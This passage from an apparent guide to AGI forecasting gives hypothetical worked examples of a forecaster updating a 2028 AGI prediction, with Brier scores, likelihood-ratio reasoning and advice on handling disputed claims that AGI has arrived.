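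> On 4 December 2026 I gave a 50 percent chance that "a developer will first finish a single AI system that can do the cognitive tasks most adults typically do, at least as well as the median adult" by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2028, if there was no deliberate slowdown. There was no slowdown, and the judges have ruled that no such system existed by then. That forecast's Brier score is 0.25, and the score for my overall forecast of 42 percent is 0.18. I wrote at the time that AI might keep failing at long, untidy tasks. It did, and I should have given that possibility more weight. I now give a 25 percent chance by the end of 2030 if there is no deliberate slowdown. I think there is a 20 percent chance of a slowdown by then, in which case the chance would be 5 percent, so my overall forecast is 21 percent.

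Most of the fall in the forecast for 2030 comes from the passage of time. The original forecast gave AGI a 65 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030, but 50 of those 65 points covered dates that have now passed without it. That leaves 15 points out of a remaining 50, or 30 percent. The forecaster then lowered the forecast from 30 to 25 percent because of AI's failures on long tasks. This implies that the forecaster considers those failures about 1.3 times as likely if AGI won't arrive by the end of 2030 as if it will.

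Showing the two steps separately makes it harder for a forecaster to keep predicting that AGI is two years away. To say "50 percent by the end of 2030" in January 2029, the forecaster would have to produce evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, enough to raise the probability from 30 percent to 50.

#### If people disagree about whether it has arrived

Suppose a developer announces AGI in December 2028 and submits its system for testing, but the tests will take months and several experts say the system falls short.

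> On 4 December 2026 I gave a 50 percent chance that "a developer will first finish a single AI system that can do the cognitive tasks most adults typically do, at least as well as the median adult" by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2028, if there was no deliberate slowdown. A developer says it has done this, but the judges haven't ruled yet, so I'm not claiming that I was right. If they have no majority by 31 December 2029, the testing body's published result will stand. The 50 percent forecast will score 0.25 either way, and my overall forecast of 42 percent will score 0.34 if the answer is yes and 0.18 if it is no. I've learned that AI can handle a month of shop accounts, which I had doubted. I think there's a 70 percent chance that the system will pass. If it fails, I give a 40 percent chance that another will be good enough by the end of 2030, so my forecast for that date is 82 percent. The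 40 and 82 percent figures assume no deliberate slowdown.

The forecaster can have an opinion about the system but should not change the test. If the test now seems badly designed, they should still accept its result for this forecast and write a better test for the next one. Otherwise believers will say the test was too strict whenever a system fails, and sceptics will say it was too easy whenever one passes.

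Legg expected such a dispute in 2009, when he wrote that sceptics would deny AGI's arrival. He may turn out to be right, but their denials would be little evidence about whether AGI had arrived. Sceptics would be about as likely to deny it either way, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.
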